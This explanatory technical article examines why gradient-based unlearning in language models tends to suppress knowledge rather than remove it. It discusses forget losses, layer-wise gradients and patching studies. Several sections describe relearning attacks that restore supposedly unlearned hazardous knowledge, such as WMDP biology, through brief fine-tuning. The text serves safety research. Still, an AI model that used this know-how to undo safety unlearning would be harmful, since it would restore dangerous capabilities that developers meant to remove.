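# Why gradient descent tends to suppress knowledge rather than remove it in language model unlearning

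## What does a forget loss ask for, and when is knowledge suppressed rather than removed?

Machine unlearning methods try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen some of its training data. Large language models memorise parts of the text they train on, including personal details and passages from copyrighted books, and privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their data erased. Developers also want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The sure way to do any of this is to delete the text from the training data and train again from scratch. That costs too much for a large model, so most methods train the finished model a little further with a new objective.

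After unlearning, many language models stop producing the unwanted text, but produce it again after brief ordinary training. Explaining why requires a few facts about how these models compute their output.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, and each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at any point is the hidden state. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each position separately.

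Much of the research on where models store facts concerns the feed-forward block. Its output is a weighted sum,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\sum_i c_i(h)\,v_i$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, the $v_i$ are fixed vectors in the model's weights (the value vectors), and the $c_i(h)$ are numbers that the block computes from $h$ (the MLP coefficients). A coefficient is large when the hidden state matches a stored pattern, and the block then adds a large multiple of the corresponding value vector to the residual stream. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, sum up earlier work on these layers by describing them as key-value memories that promote particular concepts. If that picture is right, a fact could drop out of the output because training rewrote a value vector, or because it merely turned a coefficient down and left the vector as it was.

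After the last layer the model multiplies the final hidden state by one more weight matrix, the unembedding matrix. This gives a raw score $z_j$, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the prediction loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. The probability of each token depends only on the differences between logits, so a token becomes less likely if its own logit falls or if the others rise.

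### What unlearning objectives minimise

An unlearning run usually needs a forget set, which holds the text the model should unlearn, and a retain set, which holds text on which its behaviour should stay the same. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the strict version, in which the two sets together make up the training data and the ideal result is a model trained on the retain set alone. Developers who want to remove a capability, such as knowledge of dangerous viruses, rarely know which documents the model learned it from, so they collect samples of the wanted and unwanted kinds of text instead.

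The forget loss is the quantity that training minimises in order to make the forget set less likely. Its simplest form is the ordinary prediction loss with the sign flipped, so that descending the new loss means climbing the old one. Hence the name gradient ascent (GA):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Gradient ascent (GA) on the forget text is meant to undo what gradient descent on that text taught the model. Its loss is the text's log-probability, which has no lower limit, so the loss keeps falling for as long as training continues. When Zhang and colleagues ran GA by itself, the model's performance on other tasks soon fell to zero and it began to write gibberish.

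Gradient difference adds a retain loss to hold the rest of the model in place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GD}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_R}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain term, and $\lambda=0$ gives plain GA. A common variant replaces the second term with the KL divergence between the new and original models' outputs on the retain set. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

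Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a cure for the collapse, changes the forget term itself. It compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

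The NPO loss cannot go below zero, and its push weakens as the forget text becomes less likely than under the original model. The parameter $\beta$ controls how far NPO departs from GA. Zhang and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, NPO's gradient approaches that of GA.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) perturbs hidden states instead of outputs. It pushes the activations for forget text at chosen layers towards a random direction, and a second loss term penalises any change in the activations for retain text.

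Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers these losses by taking small steps against the gradient, which it estimates from a random batch of text. Adam, which is more common for language models, divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size, so weights with small gradients still move. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze the original weight matrices and train only a correction to each. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, which limits how many independent directions the change can have.

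### Suppression, removal and the relearning attack

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort unlearning methods by what their designers intend. GA and NPO count as attempts to remove knowledge, since they reverse the training loss. RMU is grouped with methods that aim only to control the model's behaviour and accept that traces of the knowledge may remain inside it. A method's intent does not determine what remains in the weights, so researchers test for remaining knowledge with a relearning attack. They briefly fine-tune the unlearned model on text related or unrelated to the forget set and check whether the knowledge returns.

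Knowledge is suppressed if the model has stopped producing it but its weights still hold it in a form that is easy to recover. It is removed if it is as hard to relearn as it would be to learn for a model that never saw the text, and no harder. The upper limit is needed because training can make knowledge harder to learn than if the model had never seen it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained models on a corpus without most of its medical documents, and inserted occasional gradient ascent steps on some of the documents they had taken out. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed about 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match the medical loss of a model trained on the full corpus. A model that had only skipped the documents needed 0.10 million. A developer may want this extra resistance as a safeguard, but it is different from the knowledge being absent.

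Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a stricter definition of removal. Suppose a model is made to unlearn whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights would not be predictably different in a world where the answer was the other year. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ is zero, or $I(U(\theta),Y)=0$. They also point out that the number of steps a model takes to relearn a fact can't show whether it is recovering the fact or learning it afresh, unless it is compared with a model that was never taught the fact.

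They avoided this problem by using facts that don't help in guessing one another. They unlearned all of them, fine-tuned the model on four fifths (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157, so any accuracy recovered on the held-out questions had to come from information still in the weights. On Llama 3 8B they tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and kept the runs that lost at most 5% of accuracy on the retain set. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. The retain loss does not seem to be why the knowledge survived, because fine-tuning often recovered it even when they left that loss out.

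One of their datasets behaved differently. They had invented random birthdays and taught them to the model by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning, and there gradient difference and wrong-answer training gave recovery rates below 35%, though RMU's stayed high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is easier to reverse. With a single dataset of this kind they leave the point open, but it affects how much weight the standard benchmarks can bear:

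- TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) fine-tunes a model on the biographies of 200 invented authors and then asks for some of them, usually 1%, 5% or 10%, to be unlearned.
- MUSE uses news articles and the Harry Potter books, and tests for verbatim recall as well as for knowledge of the content.
- WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for hazardous knowledge, which models pick up in pretraining.

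On Deeb and Roger's evidence, a method that looks durable on TOFU may not be durable on WMDP.

Fine-tuning can still recover knowledge after unlearning with newer methods. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) tested this on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, after unlearning with RMU, ELM or their own method, K-FADE. After 200 fine-tuning steps on batches of eight texts, nearly all of the accuracy on the biology part of WMDP had returned. Fine-tuning on part of the forget set could have taught the models some answers afresh, but that is much less plausible for Wikitext, a collection of general Wikipedia articles, and fine-tuning on Wikitext returned the RMU and ELM models to their original scores. The K-FADE model recovered less from Wikitext, but fine-tuning on documents closer to the subject restored its accuracy.

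For comparison, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models of similar size on data from which they had filtered biothreat-related text. These models substantially resisted as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text. The two experiments used different models and data, so the ratio of steps is not meaningful, but the gap is still very wide. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to the middle of 2026, concludes that none of the families of methods it reviewed achieves forgetting equivalent to retraining without the data.

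A successful relearning attack is stronger evidence of suppression than a failed one is of removal. In a TOFU experiment reported in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning a GA model on text about the same topic as the forget set recovered nothing, however long it continued, but text with the same sentence structure brought back the forgotten keywords within a few updates. A model can also appear to resist relearning because it has collapsed altogether. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) distinguishes this from real resistance, and measured a gain of about 27 percentage points on WMDP after relearning an RMU version of Llama 3.1 8B.

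### Why the loss does not tell them apart

Suppose the original model answers the question about the World Health Organization with "1948" at probability 0.95, and we compare two altered versions of it. One has lost the association and spreads its probability over a hundred or so plausible years, leaving 0.01 for the right one. The other still computes the answer as before, but something in its last layer lowers the logit for "1948" until that year's probability is also 0.01. Both versions have a GA loss of $\log 0.01\approx -4.6$ on this fact and an NPO loss of about 0.02 with $\beta=1$. If they also give the same output probabilities on the retain set, the gradient difference loss is the same for both, since all of these losses depend only on output probabilities, whatever computation produced them.

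Relearning depends on something else. One small gradient step of size $\eta$ on a forgotten fact raises its log-probability, to first order, by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\approx \eta\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\rVert^2$$

The forget loss depends on the log-probability of the answer at the current weights, while the speed of relearning depends on how steeply that log-probability changes with the weights. Two models can therefore have the same forget loss and relearn at very different speeds. The slope is presumably steeper in a model that still computes the answer but suppresses it, because slightly weakening the suppression lets the answer through. This argument is a heuristic, and a real attack takes many steps, over which the slope changes.

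RMU's loss does depend on the network's internal activations, so the argument does not fully apply to it. But the loss constrains activations at only a few layers and does not specify which weights produce them, and the recovery results above suggest that this leaves enough freedom to suppress knowledge without removing it. Accuracy on the forget set also cannot distinguish suppression from removal. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested models that GA, gradient difference, NPO, RMU and a related preference method had each brought to 0% accuracy on the forget set. Fine-tuning these models on 10% or 30% of that set restored substantial accuracy on the rest.

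In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, with Korean as the knowledge to forget, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the first model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. This is a better training target than GA or NPO provides, because those losses only push probability away from the forget text, while the oracle provides a full output distribution to copy. Yet when both models were later trained on Korean, the first model learned it far faster than the oracle did. The same thing happened in an arithmetic version of the experiment, where the knowledge to forget was multiplication and division. These are small models, and a close match on sampled text does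 not guarantee a match on every possible input, but the results suggest that a better output-based loss would not be enough to remove knowledge.

Lee and colleagues also trained a randomly initialised network to imitate the oracle. It too matched the oracle's outputs, and it relearned the knowledge about as slowly as the oracle did. Only the starting weights differed between the two runs, so some weights that minimise this loss lack the knowledge, and gradient descent can reach them from a random start. Practical unlearning starts from a model that already holds the knowledge, and training from there usually suppresses it, although nothing in the loss favours suppression. The cause must be the path that training takes through the weights, beginning with the direction of the first gradient.

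## Which weights does the gradient of a forget loss change most?

One possible explanation for suppression is that the gradient of a forget loss is largest in the layers nearest the output. Those layers can lower an answer's logit directly, so training might change mostly them and barely alter the weights that hold the knowledge. The chain rule shows when the gradient is concentrated in this way, and a few researchers have measured it layer by layer in trained networks.

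### The signal at the logits

Suppose the forget set is a single token $y$ after some prompt. GA then minimises $\log p_y$, and the derivative of this loss with respect to the logits is

$$g=\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z}=e_y-p$$

Here $p$ is the vector of all token probabilities, and $e_y$ is 1 at the answer token and 0 elsewhere. Moving the logits against $g$ lowers the answer's logit in proportion to $1-p_y$ and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. The logits of the most likely wrong answers therefore rise the most.

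The length of $g$ depends on the model's confidence in the answer. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.95, $\lVert g\rVert^2$ is at most 0.005, so GA starts slowly. Once the answer's probability is close to zero, $\lVert g\rVert^2$ lies between 1 and 2. It is near 1 if the probability has spread over many wrong tokens and near 2 if one wrong token has taken nearly all of it. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) analyse the case with one wrong token in *Stable Forgetting* and point out that $g$ never dies away under GA, unlike in ordinary training, where it shrinks as the model learns the answer.

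NPO changes the strength of this signal. As Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, write it out, the NPO gradient for a forget text is the GA gradient multiplied by

$$w=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}}$$

which equals 1 at the start and falls towards 0 as the text becomes unlikely. Since $w$ is a single number for the whole text, it shrinks the gradient of every weight by the same factor. For one text and one set of weights, GA and NPO therefore divide the change among the layers in exactly the same way. Their layer patterns can differ only because NPO gives different texts different importance, or because the two runs have arrived at different weights.

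### From the logits to the weights

Any weight matrix $M$ in the network turns an input $b$ into an output $a=Mb$. If $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $a$, the gradient for $M$ is the signal arriving from above times the activation arriving from below, summed over tokens:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial M}=\sum_t \delta_t\, b_t^{\top}$$

Each token contributes a matrix of rank one, which is one reason to expect unlearning updates of low rank.

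The smallest network with an early and a late layer has two matrices, $z=UWx$. Write $h=Wx$ for the hidden state between them. For one token the gradients are $g h^{\top}$ for $U$ and $(U^{\top}g)\,x^{\top}$ for $W$. A plain gradient step of size $\eta$ then lowers the loss, to first order, by

$$\eta\left(\lVert g\rVert^2\lVert h\rVert^2+\lVert U^{\top}g\rVert^2\lVert x\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term is the fall from changing $U$, and the second is the fall from changing $W$. If $\lVert g\rVert^2=2$, $\lVert h\rVert=5$, $\lVert x\rVert=2$ and $\lVert U^{\top}g\rVert=2$, the ratio of the two terms is 50 to 16, so changing the output matrix $U$ accounts for 76% of the fall. $U$ also accounts for 76% of the squared distance the weights move, because a plain gradient step changes each matrix in proportion to its gradient.

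If $\lVert x\rVert=6$ instead, with $h$ and the rest unchanged (which requires a smaller $W$), the second term becomes 144, and the early matrix $W$ accounts for 74% of the total.

The split can shift even when the network's behaviour does not change. In the original example, multiplying $U$ by $\sqrt2$ and dividing $W$ by $\sqrt2$ leaves the function of $x$ the same, but it shortens $h$ and lengthens $U^{\top}g$. The split between $U$ and $W$ goes from 50:16 to 25:32, so $W$'s share is now 56%. Whether gradient descent on a forget loss changes the output layers most therefore depends on the norms in the particular network.

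The same calculation applies inside a feed-forward block. In the simplest version, each coefficient is $c_i=f(k_i\cdot h)$, where $k_i$ is the stored pattern (the key) and $f$ is the activation function. The gradient for a value vector $v_i$ is $c_i\,\delta$, so a step changes each value vector in proportion to its coefficient. The gradient for the key is $f'(k_i\cdot h)\,(\delta\cdot v_i)\,h$, which is large when the value vector pushes strongly towards the answer and the hidden state $h$ has a large norm. The squared gradient norms are $\lVert\delta\rVert^2\sum_i c_i^2$ for the value vectors and $\lVert h\rVert^2\sum_i f'(k_i\cdot h)^2(\delta\cdot v_i)^2$ for the keys. Whether GA mainly changes what the block stores or mainly lowers the coefficients that retrieve it depends on which of these is larger.

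GA also changes these norms as it runs. Garg and colleagues prove, for a plain multilayer network, that the logits must grow without limit if GA drives the loss to infinity. If the activations entering the last matrix stay bounded, that matrix must also grow without limit. If they don't, the matrix's gradient becomes arbitrarily large at some steps. In the two-matrix network, a growing $U$ would usually lengthen $U^{\top}g$ too, and so shift the split back towards $W$. The proof concerns pure GA run for ever, and real runs are finite. But when Garg and colleagues fine-tuned language models with gradient difference and LoRA, the weights still grew excessively, far more in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers.

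### What residual connections, normalisation and Adam change

In the two-matrix network the signal has to pass through $U$ to reach $W$. In a transformer the residual stream opens a direct route. *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (2019) gives the formula for a stack in which normalisation comes before each sub-layer:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{E}}{\partial x_l}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{E}}{\partial x_L}\left(1+\sum_{k=l}^{L-1}\frac{\partial \mathcal{F}(\mathrm{LN}(x_k);\theta_k)}{\partial x_l}\right)$$

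$\mathcal{E}$ is the loss, $x_l$ the hidden state entering sub-layer $l$, $x_L$ the final hidden state, $\mathcal{F}$ the sub-layer's computation and LN the normalisation. The 1 in the brackets means that the gradient at the output reaches every layer at full strength. The sum adds the gradient that comes back through the later layers, and early layers have more layers above them. With residual connections, we therefore have no reason to expect a weaker gradient in the early layers than in the late ones, and it may be stronger.

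The size of the gradient at each layer depends on where the model applies normalisation. The original transformer normalised the residual stream after each addition (Post-LN). Most recent language models, including the Llama family, normalise only the input to each sub-layer (Pre-LN). According to the theory in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), the gradient in a Post-LN model is large near the output and tends to decay towards the input, while in a Pre-LN model it is about the same size at every layer. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) shows that if the derivatives of the different sub-layers in a Pre-LN model are independent at initialisation, the variance of the gradient can only grow as it passes back towards the input, so lower layers get larger gradients.

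*NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) measured the average gradient of one feed-forward weight matrix at several depths of a 12-layer, 125-million-parameter language model early in training. With Pre-LN, the early layers had significantly larger gradients than the late ones, and with Post-LN the pattern was reversed. *Mix-LN* (2024) argues that deep Pre-LN layers contribute little to learning because the residual stream accumulates with depth until each block's derivative is close to the identity. All of this work concerns ordinary training, and much of it concerns networks at or near initialisation. But the backward pass is the same for a forget loss, so an architecture that gives early layers larger gradients in ordinary training may well do so in unlearning.

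Normalisation also sets the lengths of the activations. A Llama model normalises the final hidden state before the unembedding matrix, so the matrix receives an input of roughly fixed length, however long the hidden state is. The matrix's gradient uses the signal $g$ directly, but the signal passed back to the blocks shrinks in proportion to the scale of the final hidden state. A long final hidden state should therefore raise the unembedding matrix's share of the gradient and lower the blocks' share.

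Adam changes the split differently, by rescaling each weight's step. Its first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, however small the gradient. The first-order fall in loss through a matrix is then the learning rate times the sum of the absolute gradients, rather than the sum of their squares as in plain gradient descent. If $U$ and $W$ have equally many weights and the gradient is spread evenly within each matrix, the 50 to 16 split becomes $\sqrt{50}$ to $\sqrt{16}$, and the output matrix's share drops from 76% to 64%. In the version with the longer input, the share of $W$ drops from 74% to 63%.

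Both matrices move the same distance under Adam's first step, so distance alone doesn't show which had the larger gradient. Later steps are less uniform, since Adam averages gradients over time and barely moves a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign. Overall, Adam reduces the difference in how far the two matrices move, whichever has the larger gradient. LoRA usually puts adapters only on the attention and feed-forward layers, so the unembedding matrix stays frozen.

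### Image classifiers, where the late layers dominate

The evidence that seems strongest for the gradient changing weights near the output most comes from image classification. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network with four groups of layers (layers 1 to 4) and a final classifier, the head. They treated one class at a time as the forget set and measured the gradient of its loss before any unlearning step.

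Layer 3, layer 4 and the head together accounted for about 92% of the squared gradient norm on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten classes and three random seeds. On CIFAR-100 they accounted for about 81%. The CIFAR-10 average across classes ranged from 87% to 99% depending on the seed, and individual classes varied more. For the cat class, the share was 99.5% with one seed and 73% with another.

The gradient on the retain set was concentrated in the same place, with about 95% of it there on CIFAR-10 and 79% on CIFAR-100. The pattern is therefore a property of the trained network in general and does not identify the weights that store a particular class.

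The late layers of ResNet-18 produce most of the first-order fall in loss, largely because they hold most of the weights. The network widens with depth, and layer 4 and the head hold about 75% of the weights and carry about 83% of the squared gradient. With layer 3 included, the region holds about 94% of the weights, by a count over the standard architecture, and carries 92% of the squared gradient. An average weight in that region has no larger a squared gradient than an average weight before it.

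Habbati and colleagues then tested whether gradient size affects the outcome. They compared SalUn, a popular unlearning method that trains only the weights with the largest forget gradients, with training a random half of the weights and with training all of them. All three conditions used the same objective, which teaches the network random wrong labels for the forgotten class. Accuracy on that class fell to zero in every condition, but the last hidden layer still encoded it. On CIFAR-10, a simple test that classifies images by their distance from the average of five examples in that layer recognised the forgotten class 93% to 94% of the time in each condition, compared with 41.5% for a network retrained without the class.

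In a further experiment, they froze layer 4 and the head, where most of the gradient lies, and trained only the remaining 24.8% of the weights. Forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4%. On CIFAR-100, this took a median of two to three passes over the data, compared with one when the weights were chosen by gradient. Afterward, a linear classifier trained on the hidden features still identified the forgotten class nearly as well as after an update to the late layers (96.8% against 98.0% on CIFAR-10).

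In the five-example test on CIFAR-100, recovery was 59% after updates to early layers and about 25% after updates to late ones. Networks retrained without the class also scored about 25%, so on this test alone a late update looks like proper removal, even though the linear classifier still finds the class. Steepest descent explains why the late layers change most in this network, but not why information about the class remains, since it remained whichever layers were updated.

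These results are unlikely to carry over to language models, and the paper doesn't claim that they do. The late concentration in ResNet-18 arises mainly because later blocks have more weights, while the blocks of Llama 2 all have the same number. The forgotten item in the ResNet-18 experiments is also a whole class with its own output in the head, while a fact in a language model shares its output tokens with much other text.

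### Llama 2, where the early layers dominate

For a language model, the most detailed layer-by-layer record of the gradient comes from Wang and colleagues, who defined a quantity they call the G-effect. It is the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning loss with the gradient of a risk measure, normally the prediction loss. A negative G-effect on the forget set means that a small unlearning step makes the forget text less likely. For GA, whose loss is the prediction loss negated, the G-effect on the forget set is

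$$e_{\mathrm{unlearn}}=-\left\lVert\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right\rVert^2$$

The layer-by-layer values are therefore shares of a squared gradient norm, directly comparable with the image study and with the 50 to 16 split.

They computed the G-effect for Llama-2-7B on the 5% version of TOFU over about 60 steps, separately for five parts of the model: the input embedding, the shallow layers (1–11), the middle layers (12–22), the deep layers (23–33) and the unembedding matrix. Under GA, the G-effect on the forget set started near zero and fell to about −350,000, with most of the damage between steps 20 and 40. The shallow layers had by far the largest values of the three layer groups, and the input embedding had almost no G-effect. The unembedding matrix had large values which, unlike those of the other parts, did not return to near zero. Under NPO, all the values were much smaller.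 The shallow layers still had the largest, and those of the embedding and unembedding were negligible.

The slow start fits the derivation, since a model that has memorised the TOFU answers gives them high probability, so $g$ is short. The ordering of the layers doesn't fit the idea of a pull towards the output, but it does fit what Shleifer and colleagues saw in ordinary training of Pre-LN models. Wang and colleagues interpret the shallow layers' large values as damage to general knowledge stored there, but large gradients in early layers could equally be a trait of the architecture. Comparing them with the gradient of unrelated text at the same weights would help to separate these explanations.

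The unembedding matrix result under GA is the only evidence that the largest changes are near the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the matrix keeps scaling up the logits because the GA loss has no lower limit. Garg and colleagues have a theorem that predicts this. The last normalisation keeps the matrix's input roughly bounded, so the matrix has to grow for the loss to keep falling. But GA also badly damages the model. In benchmark runs on the same model and forget set, it reduced the general usefulness score to zero, even with a KL term to protect other text. NPO does less damage, so its runs are better evidence about suppression in a working model, and in those runs the unembedding matrix hardly featured among the weights that changed most. At the same weight values, the two losses divide the gradient for any one text among the weights in the same proportions, so the difference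 probably comes from how much GA had changed the model.

The embedding's negligible share plausibly comes from the small norm of its inputs. Each input is a vector with a single 1, so it has length 1, whereas a normalised hidden state with 4,096 entries, the size in Llama-2-7B, has length 64 before the layer's learned scaling. Different tokens also use different rows of the embedding matrix, so their contributions don't reinforce each other. In the other matrices, the squared gradient norm for a text contains a cross term $(\delta_t\cdot\delta_s)(b_t\cdot b_s)$ for every pair of tokens, and these terms can make the norm much larger when the inputs and signals of many tokens point the same way.

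Wang and colleagues blame GA's explosion on a factor of $1/p$, which appears when one writes the gradient of $\log p$ as the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$. In their run this factor passed $10^{17}$ around step 30. But the gradient of $p$ itself contains a factor of $p$, and the two cancel:

$$\frac{1}{p_y}\,\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial z}=\frac{1}{p_y}\,p_y\,(e_y-p)=e_y-p$$

The norm of a token's loss gradient at the logits never exceeds $\sqrt2$, however unlikely the token becomes. Any further growth in the weight gradient has to come from the activations and weights involved in backpropagation, or from tokens whose contributions point in similar directions. The proposed remedy, multiplying each token's loss by a power of $p$, still makes sense because it shrinks GA's gradient at the logits as the token becomes unlikely.

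If the gradient is generally strongest in the shallow layers, a failure to reach those layers can't explain why knowledge survives unlearning. One model and one forget set are weak evidence for that pattern, though, especially as the model learned its TOFU facts by fine-tuning and not in pretraining. The G-effect also assumes plain gradient steps, while the benchmark runs in the same paper used AdamW, a variant of Adam. Such optimisers change layers of equal size by more similar amounts than their gradients suggest, so the G-effect doesn't show how much each layer's weights changed.

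Large forget gradients are also a poor guide to which layers to train if the same layers have large gradients for everything else. In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) try to correct for this by dividing each layer's forget-gradient norm by its retain-gradient norm. They train only the layers with the highest scores and add more if the model has not forgotten enough. On TOFU, using Llama 3.2 1B and an NPO loss, this reduced a measure of leftover memorisation to 1.58 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.06 for NPO on the whole model. Choosing layers by score also gave a better trade-off than training early layers alone. They tested robustness with adversarial prompts and low-precision weights, which give weaker evidence of removal than a relearning attack would.

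A gradient norm, with or without this correction, measures how much a small change to a layer would alter the loss. It doesn't identify which changes made during training caused the model to stop giving the answer. To investigate this, researchers use activation patching, in which they copy internal activations from one version of the model into another and check whether the answer comes back.

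## Where in the model do unlearning updates take effect?

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) used patching to find which parts of an unlearned model stop it from giving an answer. They picked ten concepts each for LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, such as Harry Potter or diabetes, after checking that the original model could answer questions about them. The forget set had 6,000 passages per concept, taken from OLMo's pretraining corpus and from an open replica of LLaMA's. They unlearned these with gradient difference or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. Because the models had learned the concepts in pretraining, the results avoid TOFU's weakness of relying on freshly taught facts.

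### Restoring one component at a time

A model might stop giving an answer because its MLP coefficients changed, its value vectors changed, or its attention blocks now pass on different information. Hong and colleagues undid each change separately. They copied the original model's coefficients or attention outputs into the unlearned model as it processed the question, and they restored the value vectors by putting the original weights back. They restored five consecutive layers at a time, at every depth of the network.

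They measured the result with a Knowledge Recovery Score (KRS):

$$\mathrm{KRS}=1-\frac{\ell_{\mathrm{restored}}}{\ell_{\mathrm{unlearned}}}$$

Here $\ell_{\mathrm{unlearned}}$ is the mean squared difference between the unlearned model's logits and the original model's, averaged over 30 generated tokens for each of ten questions per concept. $\ell_{\mathrm{restored}}$ is the same quantity after the restoration. A score of 1 means the logits match the original model's, and 0 means the restoration brought them no closer. Because the differences are squared, a score of 0.8 leaves the typical logit error at $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 45%, of its previous size. The score covers every token in the vocabulary, so it measures how far the whole output, including its style, returns to normal, and a high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

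Restoring the value vectors at any depth recovered almost none of the original output, but restoring the coefficients of just the last two or three layers recovered most of it.

| Component restored | KRS when other components could react | KRS when other components kept their unlearned values |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 | very small |
| Attention outputs | above 0.3 | up to about 0.08 (LLaMA) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
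| MLP coefficients, last few layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at the peak | not applicable |

The last column comes from a stricter version of the experiment. Later feed-forward blocks compute their coefficients from a hidden state that includes attention outputs, so restoring attention can also repair the coefficients. When Hong and colleagues held the coefficients and value vectors at their unlearned values, most of the gain from restoring attention disappeared, but the gain from the late coefficients remained.

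The high score from restoring only the late coefficients also means that the value vectors in those layers are mostly intact, because each coefficient multiplies a value vector. Suppose that in the original model a coefficient of 4 multiplies a value vector that adds 2 to the answer's logit per unit, for a total of 8. Unlearning lowers the coefficient to 0.5 and the vector's effect only slightly, to 1.9 per unit, so the total falls to 0.95. Restoring the vector raises the total only to 1.0, while restoring the coefficient raises it to 7.6. If unlearning had also cut the vector's effect to 0.2 per unit, restoring the coefficient would raise the total only to 0.8.

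The evidence about value vectors in earlier layers is weaker. If the late coefficients stay low, restoring an earlier vector may not visibly change the output, even if unlearning had damaged it. A test that restores five layers at a time could also miss small edits spread over thirty layers. Hong and colleagues conclude that these methods leave the knowledge in the value vectors essentially unchanged, but their experiment does not fully support this for layers before the last few.

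### Late feed-forward blocks, not the unembedding matrix

Wang and colleagues measured large gradients in the unembedding matrix under GA, and these didn't fade. But in Hong and colleagues' runs the matrix hardly changed. Its cosine similarity before and after unlearning was above 0.999, which means it changed by less than 4.5% of its norm if the norm stayed the same. Hong and colleagues leave open whether such a small change could still matter, and they don't give the cosine similarity for the feed-forward weights, which may have changed just as little.

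The patching results are a better reason to discount the matrix. Every restored model kept the unlearned matrix, and the best restorations still scored above 0.9, so the matrix can explain only a small part of the change in the logits. In these experiments, unlearning "in the output layers" means lowering or otherwise changing the coefficients in the last feed-forward blocks. This may also need a smaller weight change than editing the matrix, which every output token shares.

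If late coefficients control the model's behaviour in general, changing them should affect answers to unrelated questions too. Hong and colleagues tested this with DPO, gradient difference, and NPO with and without a KL term. They used BLEU, a measure of word overlap, to compare each model's answers before and after unlearning. As training went on, overlap fell for both the forgotten concepts and unrelated ones. This fits their explanation, but damage to almost any weights that the two kinds of question share would have the same effect. BLEU also falls when a model rephrases a correct answer.

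### Hidden states before and after unlearning

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found a similar late effect with a different method. They translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on its facts. They then trained the models to forget two of the 200 invented authors, mainly using DPO with refusals such as "I'm not sure" as the preferred response. In Qwen, they compared the hidden states of the fine-tuned and unlearned models at the last token of each question, layer by layer. The cosine similarity stayed very high through the first two-thirds of the layers, then dropped sharply.

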